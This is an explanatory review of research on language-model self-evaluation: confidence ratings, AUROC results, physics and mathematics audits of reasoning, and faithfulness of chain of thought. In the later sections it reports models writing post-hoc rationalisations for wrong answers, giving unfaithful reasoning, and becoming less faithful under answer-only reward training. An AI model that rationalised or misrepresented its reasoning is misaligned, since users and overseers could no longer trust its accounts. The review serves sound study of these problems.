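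Models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging those of smaller models. One likely reason is that the wrong answers a model gives are the ones it is likely to rate as plausible.

The same paper introduced P(IK), short for "I know", the model's estimate of the probability that it will answer a question correctly, made before it proposes an answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output of the model to predict the share that were right. The AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.624 on school mathematics and 0.606 on story completion. Training on four kinds of task raised the mathematics figure to 0.752, although the four did not include mathematics problems of that kind.

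P(IK) doesn't depend on any particular answer, so it cannot detect a mistake in one. Kadavath and colleagues also acknowledge that the model might be learning how hard questions are in general rather than which ones it can answer. They partly addressed this by comparing two models of similar ability with different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

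### Mixed results since then

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, asked whether P(True) is worth the extra prompt. A model choosing between several options already assigns each one a probability, which can serve as a confidence score without another prompt. Phalod compared P(True) with two versions of this score in five open models of up to 8 billion parameters. One version sums the log-probabilities of an option's tokens, and the other averages them so that long options are not at a disadvantage.

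On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Qwen-7B's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886, against 0.555 for the averaged score. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the P(True) of TinyLlama, a much smaller model, had an AUROC of 0.363, against 0.562 for the averaged score. Because 0.363 is below 0.5, the answers TinyLlama rated low were generally more likely to be right than those it rated high.

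Phalod's error rates also show how much less a user should trust an answer with a low rating. The table splits Qwen-7B's answers into a higher-rated half and a lower-rated half.

| Questions | Right overall | Right in higher-rated half | Right in lower-rated half |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 60% | 88% | 33% |
| TruthfulQA | 53% | 65% | 41% |

If a rating in the lower half counts as a failure, the likelihood ratio of failure is about 3.1 on the science questions and 1.6 on the misconception questions. Phalod suggests that a model may detect fragile reasoning in its own answer but miss a fluently worded false claim, though the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

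On TruthfulQA, the summed score did better than P(True) for Qwen-7B, with an AUROC of 0.742 against 0.667. The comparison is slightly uneven because the two methods sometimes pick different answers. For Qwen-1.5B on the same questions, changing the prompt to describe the task as an audit raised the AUROC of P(True) from 0.548 to 0.620.

P(True) did worse on questions about tables. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) found AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 for three models on questions about Wikipedia tables. On the harder TableBench, they ranged from 0.423 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.768 for GPT-4o. Asking for confidence in a different way could change the result substantially. On the Wikipedia questions, the percentages Gemini gave along with its answers had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.507 for its P(True). GPT-4o's percentages averaged 99.5%, although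 it was right only 76% of the time.

Voss got better results by checking whether an answer was stable, which doesn't require the model to give an argument or rate its answer. One method gave the model the same table in four file formats, and others sampled five answers to the same prompt. These methods had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.86 on TableBench. Answers that were the same in all four formats were right more than 85% of the time, while those that were the same in fewer than three were right less than 40% of the time.

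Statistical correction can fix a score's calibration without making the score better at identifying errors. Voss reduced the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers) for Llama-3.3-70B's percentages from 0.315 to about 0.03, but the AUROC stayed at 0.518, barely better than chance.

The advantage of larger models has also become less clear. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Ministral-3-3B, a small open model that was about half as accurate. P(True) worked better for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.57. It worked better for the small model on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many academic subjects (0.67 against 0.62), and slightly better on medical entrance questions (0.65 against 0.64). This doesn't necessarily mean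 that GPT-4.1 is a worse checker, because each model rated its own answers and a stronger model's remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

### The tendency to affirm any answer

Models tend to accept whatever answer a prompt contains, especially on topics they have little information about. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. In their example, a model with no information about who Kang Ji-hwan is might give 60% confidence to the claim that Kang was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that Kang was born in 1990.

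They correct for this by having the model produce plausible alternative answers, known as distractors, and rate each one separately. In its simplest form the correction is

corrected rating = rating of the answer / max(1, total rating of the answer and its distractors)

Suppose a model rates two answers at 0.9 each. It rates the first answer's three distractors at 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, so the four ratings total 1, and dividing by that total leaves the answer at 0.9. It rates the second answer's distractors at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the total is 3 and the answer's rating falls to 0.3. The corrected ratings suggest that the model has some information about the first question and little about the second. The full formula gives less weight to distractors that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer.

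Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The ten ratings tended to have a higher total when the model's own answer was wrong, as suggestibility predicts. The answer the model was most likely to write was also its highest-rated one on only 592 questions. Their final score therefore averages the corrected rating with how often the answer recurs when the model tries again. With ten calls to the model, this score was better calibrated than repeated sampling alone with 100 calls.

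In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) used a simpler version of the correction, which reduced the calibration error of P(True) for Llama 3.2-3B from 0.161 to 0.065. They then trained four small models to state confidence closer to the corrected score, which cut the calibration error of their stated confidence by 56% to 78%. They had picked these models because the corrected score was already better calibrated than the stated confidence, so the method may not work as well on other models.

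Kapikiran and colleagues added "none of the above" to a list of the model's own candidate answers and treated a high probability for that option as a sign of doubt. This improved AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons. In 2022, Anthropic's models had handled the same option poorly and were strongly biased against choosing it.

Low ratings can still be useful when a model is suggestible. Suppose a model rates 98% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones above the cut-off. A high rating is then only weak evidence that an answer is right, but a wrong answer is ten times as likely as a right one to get a low rating (20% versus 2%). Even so, low ratings catch only a fifth of the wrong answers.

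### Frontier and reasoning models

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each in March and April 2026. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, without being asked to reason first. The AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.765 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.649.

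On average across the models, the ratings were most informative on applied and professional subjects (0.750) and least informative on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). A user can often ask for a checkable argument in mathematics or physics, so an argument may be most useful where self-ratings are least informative.

The quality of a model's ratings did not carry over from one format to another. Twenty of the models had taken a separate test in which they chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Their scores on that test did not predict their scores on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers, which makes c 0.05. Even if it had withdrawn every wrong answer, a withdrawal would have been 1.05 times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one. Yet its confidence scores on MMLU had a respectable AUROC of 0.769.

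Strong models are hard to test because they make few errors. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.919 on 108 medical cases, but it got only six cases wrong. GPT-5-nano, which got 31 wrong, had an AUROC of 0.644. GPT-5.5 made too few errors for the test to measure how well its confidence separated the two.

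A self-rating should also be compared with the probability the model assigned to its answer. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.895 for the answer probabilities of GPT-6 Luna Decisions on 1,271 questions. The model assigned a probability of at least 90% to 979 of its answers, and only 26 of those were wrong.

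A model's rating of its own answer may contain information that the answer's probability does not. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked GPT-4o and three open models 1,000 factual questions and had each model rate its answers in a separate prompt. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the answer probabilities did. But when the researchers repeated the questions with an option not to answer, the ratings helped predict which ones a model would decline, even after the researchers allowed for the answer probabilities. They also changed the internal activity associated with confidence in one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, which declined less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it. A low rating therefore seems to reflect something that influences the model's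 behaviour, whether or not the rating is accurate.

P(True) doesn't fit reasoning models well, because they write out long chains of thought before they answer. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, tested 34 confidence scores on models that handle both images and text, and note that P(True) was not designed for reasoning models. The probability a reasoning model assigns to the word "True" may mostly reflect the conclusion it has just written down.

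Programs trained to check a model's full written reasoning also predict poorly whether its answer is right. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 pieces of reasoning from six open models, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and mathematics. They trained a range of programs to predict whether the final answer was right, using either the text or the model's internal activity. The best program, which read the text, had an AUROC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

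### Reasoning before the rating

Asking a model to argue for its answer before rating it might make the rating more accurate, because working through the steps could expose an error, but defending the answer could also make the model too confident in it. The cleanest test would have a model rate the same answers with and without first arguing for them. The closest experiments to this have suggestive but conflicting results.

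In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident. Reasoning models got 48.7% of the judgements right, while a system that could search for evidence got 89.3%. Knowing what experts think requires information that reasoning can't supply, so the result may not extend to mathematics.

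*CALIBER* (2026) points out that before reasoning, a model can only estimate whether it is likely to solve the problem, while afterwards it can estimate whether its answer is correct. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to give both estimates reduced its calibration error on a set of mathematics problems by 52.5% compared with the best single-estimate method. The rating after reasoning can therefore be useful with suitable training, which most models have not had.

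*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which models answered a question, reviewed the answer for problems, and then answered again. Accuracy fell for every model tested. GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% on school mathematics after two rounds, and GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% on commonsense questions after one.

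One version of the review prompt asked the model to verify its answer and give an explanation. With this prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy in mathematics fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%. Llama 2, a weaker model, abandoned many right answers despite the request for an explanation, and its accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 64% to 24% in the first round.

The models could sometimes improve an answer but could not identify which answers needed improving. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy in mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the key, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. The review prompt may have encouraged changes by suggesting that something could be wrong. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that accuracy also drops when a user challenges the model's answer.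 A change of answer under questioning is therefore only weak evidence that the original answer was wrong.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputed the general conclusion. The 2023 experiments also used models that are now obsolete. Current reasoning models check and revise their work as they go, so often that Khanmohammadi and colleagues could divide the reasoning into sections using phrases that signal self-correction. Some can also judge written arguments well, as Fable 5 did in Yeadon and colleagues' physics test.

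Self-rating improved less in Cacioli's data. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 80 MMLU questions wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. Opus 4.5 got 35% of these right. On the rest, its average confidence fell to 81, from 89 for Opus 4.1, but this was still much too high for wrong answers.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

A low rating may mean that the model usually gets this kind of question wrong, or that it has detected a problem with this particular answer. An ordinary AUROC doesn't distinguish between the two. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates them by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, which controls for its difficulty.

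Suppose a model tries an easy question and a hard one ten times each. It gets the easy one right nine times and rates every attempt at 90%. It gets the hard one right once and rates every attempt at 10%. The ratings are perfectly calibrated, and their AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. They distinguish the easy question from the hard one, but within either question the AUROC is 0.5, because the right and wrong attempts have the same rating.

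Such ratings would help a user decide which questions to take to an expert, but not choose between two answers to the same question. They could also lead to double counting. If a user already knows that the model gets only 10% of such questions right, a rating of 10% adds nothing and should not lower the user's estimate further. A specific error in an argument, however, can distinguish a bad attempt from a good one at the same question.

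The language of the prompt that asks for a rating can affect the rating, even when the question and answer stay the same. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models in six languages. Changing only the language of the rating prompt shifted the calibration error by up to 0.04.

The human reviewers also read a sample of the models' multiple-choice answers, each with a brief explanation. On 14% of these, the reviewers' overall verdict differed from the result of checking only the chosen option, mainly because the option was right but the justification was wrong. A high self-rating on such an answer would be accurate about the option but would not warn the user about the faulty justification.

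## Right answers with wrong arguments: audits of written reasoning

In an audit of written reasoning, graders mark each answer right or wrong and separately check the argument for errors, to measure how often right answers come with bad arguments.

### Errors in 237 physics solutions

Yeadon and colleagues audited the solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for their 79 physics questions. Each model solved every question once, for a total of 237 solutions. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of them, and two AI models debated where the errors were in all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without knowing who had proposed which label.

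Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error in their reasoning, 24 had a right answer and an error, and 83 had a wrong answer and an error. Errors therefore appeared in 16% of solutions with right answers (24/154) and in all of those with wrong answers, which made an error about 6.4 times as likely when the answer was wrong. Before reading a solution, one would give its answer a 35% chance of being wrong (83/237). Finding an error in the reasoning should raise that to 78% (83/107).

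Most of the 24 errors behind right answers did little harm. Eight were in a line of thought that the model later corrected or abandoned. In one solution, for example, the model gave the wrong value for a property of a quantum channel and calculated the right one several steps later. Seven were in claims outside the scope of the question. Another seven were calculation mistakes that happened not to change the result, as when a model introduced the same wrong factor twice and the two cancelled out.

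Only two of the 24 solutions lacked a valid argument for the answer. One was the solution about the violin mute. The other was for a question that asked how many numbers in a certain series lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of the numbers were equal. They are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but its count was right because both are below 14.

How much a failure should count therefore depends on how strictly the reader defines one.

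| What counts as a failure | Right answers that fail | Likelihood ratio of failure | Chance wrong after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any false step | 24 of 154 | 6.4 | 78% |
| A false step in the derivation of the answer | 9 of 154 | 17 | 90% |
| No valid argument for the answer | 2 of 154 | 77 | 98% |

The middle row adds the seven harmless miscalculations to the two invalid arguments. An argument with two errors that cancel out is strictly unsound, but a reader could easily repair it.

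Two cases are too few to establish the ratio of 77, and the data are also consistent with a true ratio of 25 or of several hundred. The reviewers had access to the correct answers, so they may have read solutions with right answers less suspiciously and missed errors in them. In 21% of the cases that both reviewed, the physicists and the AI models disagreed about whether the solution contained any error. Even so, the audit suggests that when a strong model answers questions like these correctly, it can usually give a valid argument.

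### When a model does the checking

The ratios above apply to a reader who finds the same errors as the panel. Most users would have to rely on another model to find them. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight AI checkers without giving them the correct answers, and for four of these the published figures are enough to estimate how much an objection should change a reader's confidence in the answer.

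| Checker | Objects to wrong answers (1 − s) | Objects to right answers (1 − c) | Likelihood ratio of failure | Chance wrong after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83% | 9% | about 9 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 23% | 3.6 | 66% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 37% | 27% | 1.4 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99% | 92% | 1.07 | 37% |

An objection from Fable 5 is better evidence of a wrong answer than an error found by the panel, for which the ratio was 6.4, because Fable 5 objected to only about a third of the right answers that had errors in their reasoning. A checker that misses harmless errors is worse at finding errors, but its objections can be a better guide to whether the answer is wrong.

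When the researchers supplied the true answer and described it as known to be correct, the checkers objected to 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. They got no better at finding errors in the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, although the prompt warned them that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. Much of the improvement probably came from comparing each solution's answer with the supplied one. Qwen3-32B, a weak checker, objected to 96% of the wrong answers when it had the true answer, almost as many as Fable 5 (99%).

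The researchers then took 82 solutions with wrong answers and gave the checkers each solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. The checkers objected 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer. Fable 5 objected to 19% of these solutions and Gemini to 27%. In 177 cases, a checker given no answer had correctly identified the first wrong step. When given the false answer, the checkers passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

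Conversely, objections rose by 58 points when the researchers took 50 error-free solutions and presented a wrong answer as correct. In 83% of the new objections, the checkers faulted a step in the reasoning that the panel had judged sound, rather than the conclusion.

A checker's verdict on an argument therefore depends partly on whether the conclusion matches what the checker already believes. For Fable 5, a false belief that the answer was right raised s from 0.17 to 0.81. If a user tells a checker which answer to expect, its approval largely reflects the user's own opinion and adds little evidence that the answer is right.

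### Shortcuts and miracle steps

Audits in mathematics have also found right answers with bad arguments. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Claude checked the solutions and found flawed reasoning behind 26% of the right answers. Even if every wrong answer also had flawed reasoning, a flaw would be only 3.8 times as likely behind a wrong answer as behind a right one.

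In one example, the problem is to find the smallest number of weighings on a balance that will identify the one counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The model correctly answered two, but its argument began by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. These would not balance even if all four were genuine, so everything the model deduced from the result was unsupported.

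Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified 131 such flaws in right answers from a model with 4 billion parameters:

- In 34 cases the model used an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0.
- In 22 cases a wrong method happened to give the right number. Crossing out both sixes in 16/64, for instance, leaves 1/4.
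- In 21 cases the model generalised from a few examples.
- In 21 cases the right result appeared suddenly after reasoning that did not lead to it. The researchers call these miracle steps.
- In 18 cases the model made an unproved assumption that turned out to be true.
- In 15 cases the error made no difference to the answer.

In one solution with a miracle step, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tried two pairs that did not work. It then wrote down the right pair without saying where it came from, checked it for the number 1 only, and declared the problem solved.

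To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems where the model's argument had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those where it had other flaws. They think the model had probably memorised many of these answers in training, though the evidence is only a correlation. If so, the model resembles Mr Truetemp, and its written argument has little to do with why the answer is right.

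Stronger models had the same problem, at least on 32 questions chosen because every right answer from the small model had come with a flawed argument. GPT-5 gave flawed arguments for 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 8 of 27, Claude 4 Sonnet for 11 of 26 and o4-mini for 12 of 25. The rates on ordinary questions would presumably be lower.

When Mang and colleagues rewarded the small model for the quality of its whole solution rather than only its answer, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, because the model wrote longer derivations, which left more room for small mistakes. A reader who rejected every solution with a false step would have missed part of the improvement.

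A larger audit, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), looked for answers that models had reached by guessing, numerical search or another shortcut instead of the kind of derivation the question was meant to test. Shortcuts produced 8% to 44% of frontier models' right answers, depending on the model. The share rose with difficulty, from 2% on ordinary mathematics problems to 28% on olympiad problems and 37% on Humanity's Last Exam.

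A shortcut can still prove an answer. In one case, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated that the primes were near 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues classify this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the question was meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the multiplication proves the answer is right. Other shortcuts prove nothing, as when a model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" and proposed an answer.

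A shortcut in a model's solution may be only very weak evidence that its answer is wrong. GPT-5.5 took shortcuts in 22% of all its solutions and 21% of those with right answers, which implies about 23% of those with wrong answers, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. The true difference could be larger, because the automatic judge that identified the shortcuts agreed with human experts only 75% of the time.

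In another experiment, Ren and colleagues instructed a model to avoid shortcuts on a set of difficult mathematics problems and to decline if no valid derivation was available, which comes close to asking it to answer only if it can justify the answer. The share of problems it declined rose from zero to 27.3%, and the share it answered correctly fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. About 51% of the answers it still gave were right (37.3/72.7), almost the same as before. That percentage would have been much higher if declining had mainly removed wrong answers. The instruction may also have changed how the model solved the problems, but these results suggest that lacking an acceptable derivation was almost no evidence against an answer.

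This is very different from the ratio of 77 in physics. Part of the difference comes from the definition, since Ren and colleagues reject some arguments that do prove the answer. The questions probably matter too. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts especially common on problems with short, easily verified answers, which a model can find by search. Yeadon and colleagues chose physics questions that required several steps of reasoning, so a model that made a mistake along the way would usually get the wrong answer.

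### Arguments made to fit an answer

A model can also settle on an answer first and then write an argument for it. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022), an early study of this, tested InstructGPT, a now long-obsolete OpenAI model, on 250 short puzzles. Each puzzle listed facts such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and asked a question such as who hangs out with a student. In one version, the model answered first and explained afterwards.

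Ye and Durrett checked whether each answer followed from its explanation and whether the explanation matched the facts in the puzzle. Their percentages imply the following results for the 137 right answers and 113 wrong ones.

| Check | Right answers that pass (c) | Wrong answers that pass (s) | Likelihood ratio of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer follows from the explanation | 98% | 92% | 3.6 |
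| The explanation matches the facts | 88% | 8% | 7.4 |

When the model was wrong, it nearly always made up facts that would have made it right. The logic was sound in 92% of the wrong answers, but comparing the explanation with the puzzle would have caught 92% of them. When an explanation did not match the facts, the answer was wrong 86% of the time. Ye and Durrett raised the model's accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8% by going through its five most likely answers and rejecting those with false explanations. Their method needs a reliable list of facts, which people who ask a model a question often lack.

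*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2024) found that later models also often gave persuasive, confident explanations for wrong answers. It asked the leading models of the time how many sisters Alice's brother has, given how many brothers and sisters Alice has. The answer is one more than Alice's number of sisters, because Alice is also his sister. GPT-4 was nearly always right with some numbers and nearly always wrong with others.

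In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give more direct evidence that an answer can come before its argument. They studied five small models on questions with two possible answers. They could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity just before it began to reason, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. They then altered this activity to push the models towards wrong answers. Some of the resulting arguments contained invented premises, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. A reader can catch a faulty conclusion by checking the logic, but has to know the subject to catch an invented premise.

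Developers sometimes use this ability deliberately. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (*STaR*, 2022) trained a model on its own explanations. When it got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for an explanation. If the explanation led to the right answer, they kept it without checking the reasoning and trained the model on it as if there had been no hint. The trained model scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, about the same as a model 30 times larger. Developers still generate reasoning backwards from known answers, and *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) warns of misleading explanations that only justify the given answer.

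The hint helps because writing an argument for a known answer is easier than finding the answer. If the answer is right, the hint can raise c by leading the model to an argument it would not otherwise have found. If the answer is wrong, some of the arguments will pass an imperfect checker and raise s.

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and it gives an acceptable argument for 90% of its right answers (c = 0.9) and 20% of its wrong ones (s = 0.2). It then learns to write acceptable arguments for half of the answers that would have failed, both right and wrong, which raises c to 0.95 and s to 0.6. Wrong answers are still 8 times as likely to fail as right ones, because the failure rate has halved for both, and an answer that fails still has only a 23% chance of being right. But only 40% of wrong answers now fail, down from 80%, and the chance that an answer that passes is right falls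 from 91% to 79%. Easy rationalisation therefore mainly reduces the value of a pass. It weakens the evidence from a failure only if it lets a larger share of the failing wrong answers pass than of the failing right ones.

One way to detect rationalisation is to ask a model both a question and its reverse. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) put 4,834 pairs of questions to 15 frontier models of the time and one pretrained model with no further training. Each pair had the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", so a model that said yes to both, or no to both, had to be wrong once.

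Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered in 198 of 200 attempts that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Its reasoning correctly placed the river in the northern hemisphere and the salt flat in the southern. But in 126 of 200 attempts it also answered that Salar de Arizaro is not south of the Ajay River, in one case on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

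The researchers counted a pair only if a model gave the same answer in at least 15 of 20 attempts and the error fitted a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. By this standard, they counted 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and only two pairs (0.04%) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The models often cited different facts for the two questions, such as two release dates for the same film. This need not be rationalisation, since different wording might lead a model to recall different facts. But in about 18% of a typical model's inconsistent pairs, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed.

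If a model argues equally well for both answers to a question, its argument for either one is almost no evidence. A user can check this without knowing the subject by asking the model to argue for each answer in a separate conversation. If the model argues well for only one answer, the user learns less, because a model can be consistently wrong.

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for illogical steps in right answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem asked for which n there are positive integers a, b and c such that 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an example for n = 1, tried a single combination for n = 2, and then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every larger n. The answer, n = 1, was right. In a separate conversation, the same model correctly labelled the step invalid.

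Illogical steps tended to recur on the same problems, so repeated attempts at an argument are far from independent. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems where they had confirmed an illogical step, 65% of the solutions contained one, compared with 18.8% overall.

They conclude that written reasoning is often more useful for discounting bad answers than for certifying good ones. The physics audit supports this only for some checkers. An objection from Fable 5 multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by about 9, while a pass multiplies the odds that it is right by about 5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures are 3.6 and 4.8, so a pass is slightly stronger evidence than an objection.

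### Whether the stated reason moved the answer

Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful reasoning. In the first, the model settles on an answer and then writes reasoning to support it. In the second, the steps sound coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer.

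Faithfulness matters most when the argument fails, since a sound argument proves its conclusion whether or not the model used it to reach the answer. An error in the argument has probably made the answer wrong if the model derived the answer from that argument, but it is much weaker evidence against an answer that came from somewhere else, such as memory.

The simplest test is to interrupt the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes cutting off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asking for its answer. If the answer has stopped changing halfway through, the model probably wrote the rest of the reasoning after reaching its conclusion. Reasoning written afterwards can still be an accurate account, though. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning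 when their beliefs were strong, but were more likely to give unfaithful reasoning when their beliefs were weak.

Gemma 2 9B, one of the models Cox and colleagues tested, detected anachronisms about equally well without reasoning (87.4%) and with it (87.8%), but reasoning raised its accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4% to 89.6%. This suggests that an error in its argument is stronger evidence of a wrong answer in logical deduction than in detecting anachronisms, though the researchers did not test this.

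Mistaken reasoning may lead a model to a wrong answer even when it could easily have reached the right one without reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning behind right answers about anachronisms with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran a larger test of this kind on 12 open reasoning models and 7,186 problems. They inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. A result counted as faithful only if the model changed its reasoning or answer in response and explained any switch from one conclusion to another. By this standard, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Most failures were unexplained switches, such as when a model ignored the inserted argument and gave a different answer without mentioning the flaw.

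Models were faithful in 24% of programming cases and 28% of mathematics cases, compared with 70% of legal ones. These figures may understate how faithful the models are, because the published definition also counts a model as unfaithful if it openly rejects the inserted argument and keeps its original conclusion, since neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed. However, Han and colleagues found that a lack of any change caused fewer failures than an unexplained switch.

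Faithfulness was a poor predictor of accuracy. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the correlation was 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This analysis compares average scores rather than individual answers, so an unfaithful argument could still be a sign that a particular answer is wrong.

Training reasoning models mainly by rewarding right final answers may make their written arguments less faithful. Han and colleagues studied two families of small models, comparing versions trained on worked examples with versions then trained further with such rewards. The further training reduced the share of faithful results from 60% to 46% in one family and from 61% to 51% in the other. A reward for a right answer doesn't depend on whether the model based that answer on its written argument, so an error in the argument may become a weaker sign that the answer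 is wrong.

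## Models trained to convince a checker

Developers can reward a model for its arguments as well as its answers, or accept an answer only if its argument passes a checker. They decide in advance what a failure means. How much a failure reveals about the answer still depends on c and s, but developers can try to control both.

### Interactive proofs

The theory behind these systems comes from computer science research on interactive proofs. According to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025), Shafi Goldwasser and her co-authors introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In these proofs, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a much weaker checker over several rounds, trying to convince it that a statement is true. The checker chooses its questions partly at random.

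In a standard illustration, a colour-blind checker holds two balls that they cannot tell apart. The prover says that one is red and the other green. The checker hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. A prover with normal sight can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. Ten correct answers therefore give the checker excellent evidence that the colours differ, even though the checker cannot see the difference.

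An interactive proof has two guarantees. If the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the checker with a high probability, c. If the statement is false, no prover can convince the checker with more than a small probability, s, whatever strategy they use. In the example, c is 1 and s is 1/1,024. Because c is 1, a single wrong reply from a prover with normal sight would show that the balls are the same colour.

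The guarantee on s applies to every prover, but the guarantee on c applies only to a prover who can follow the right strategy. A second colour-blind person, for example, would soon give a wrong reply even if the balls were red and green. The checker can therefore trust a pass without knowing anything about the prover, but can't learn much from a failure without knowing what the prover can do.

### Models that prove their own answers

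*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to trained models. A self-proving model answers a question and then tries to prove to a checking program that its answer is correct. People design the program for that type of question. The program accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. This holds for every question and every prover, including one with unlimited computing power that knows the program's code.

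For every question, some honest prover can also get the right answer accepted, but the trained model may not be that prover. Amit and colleagues define the model's verifiability as an average, the probability that it gets its answer accepted on a question drawn at random from a particular distribution. A model with a verifiability of 96% is right on at least 96% − s of the questions from that distribution, but it may still be unable to prove its answer to a given user's question.

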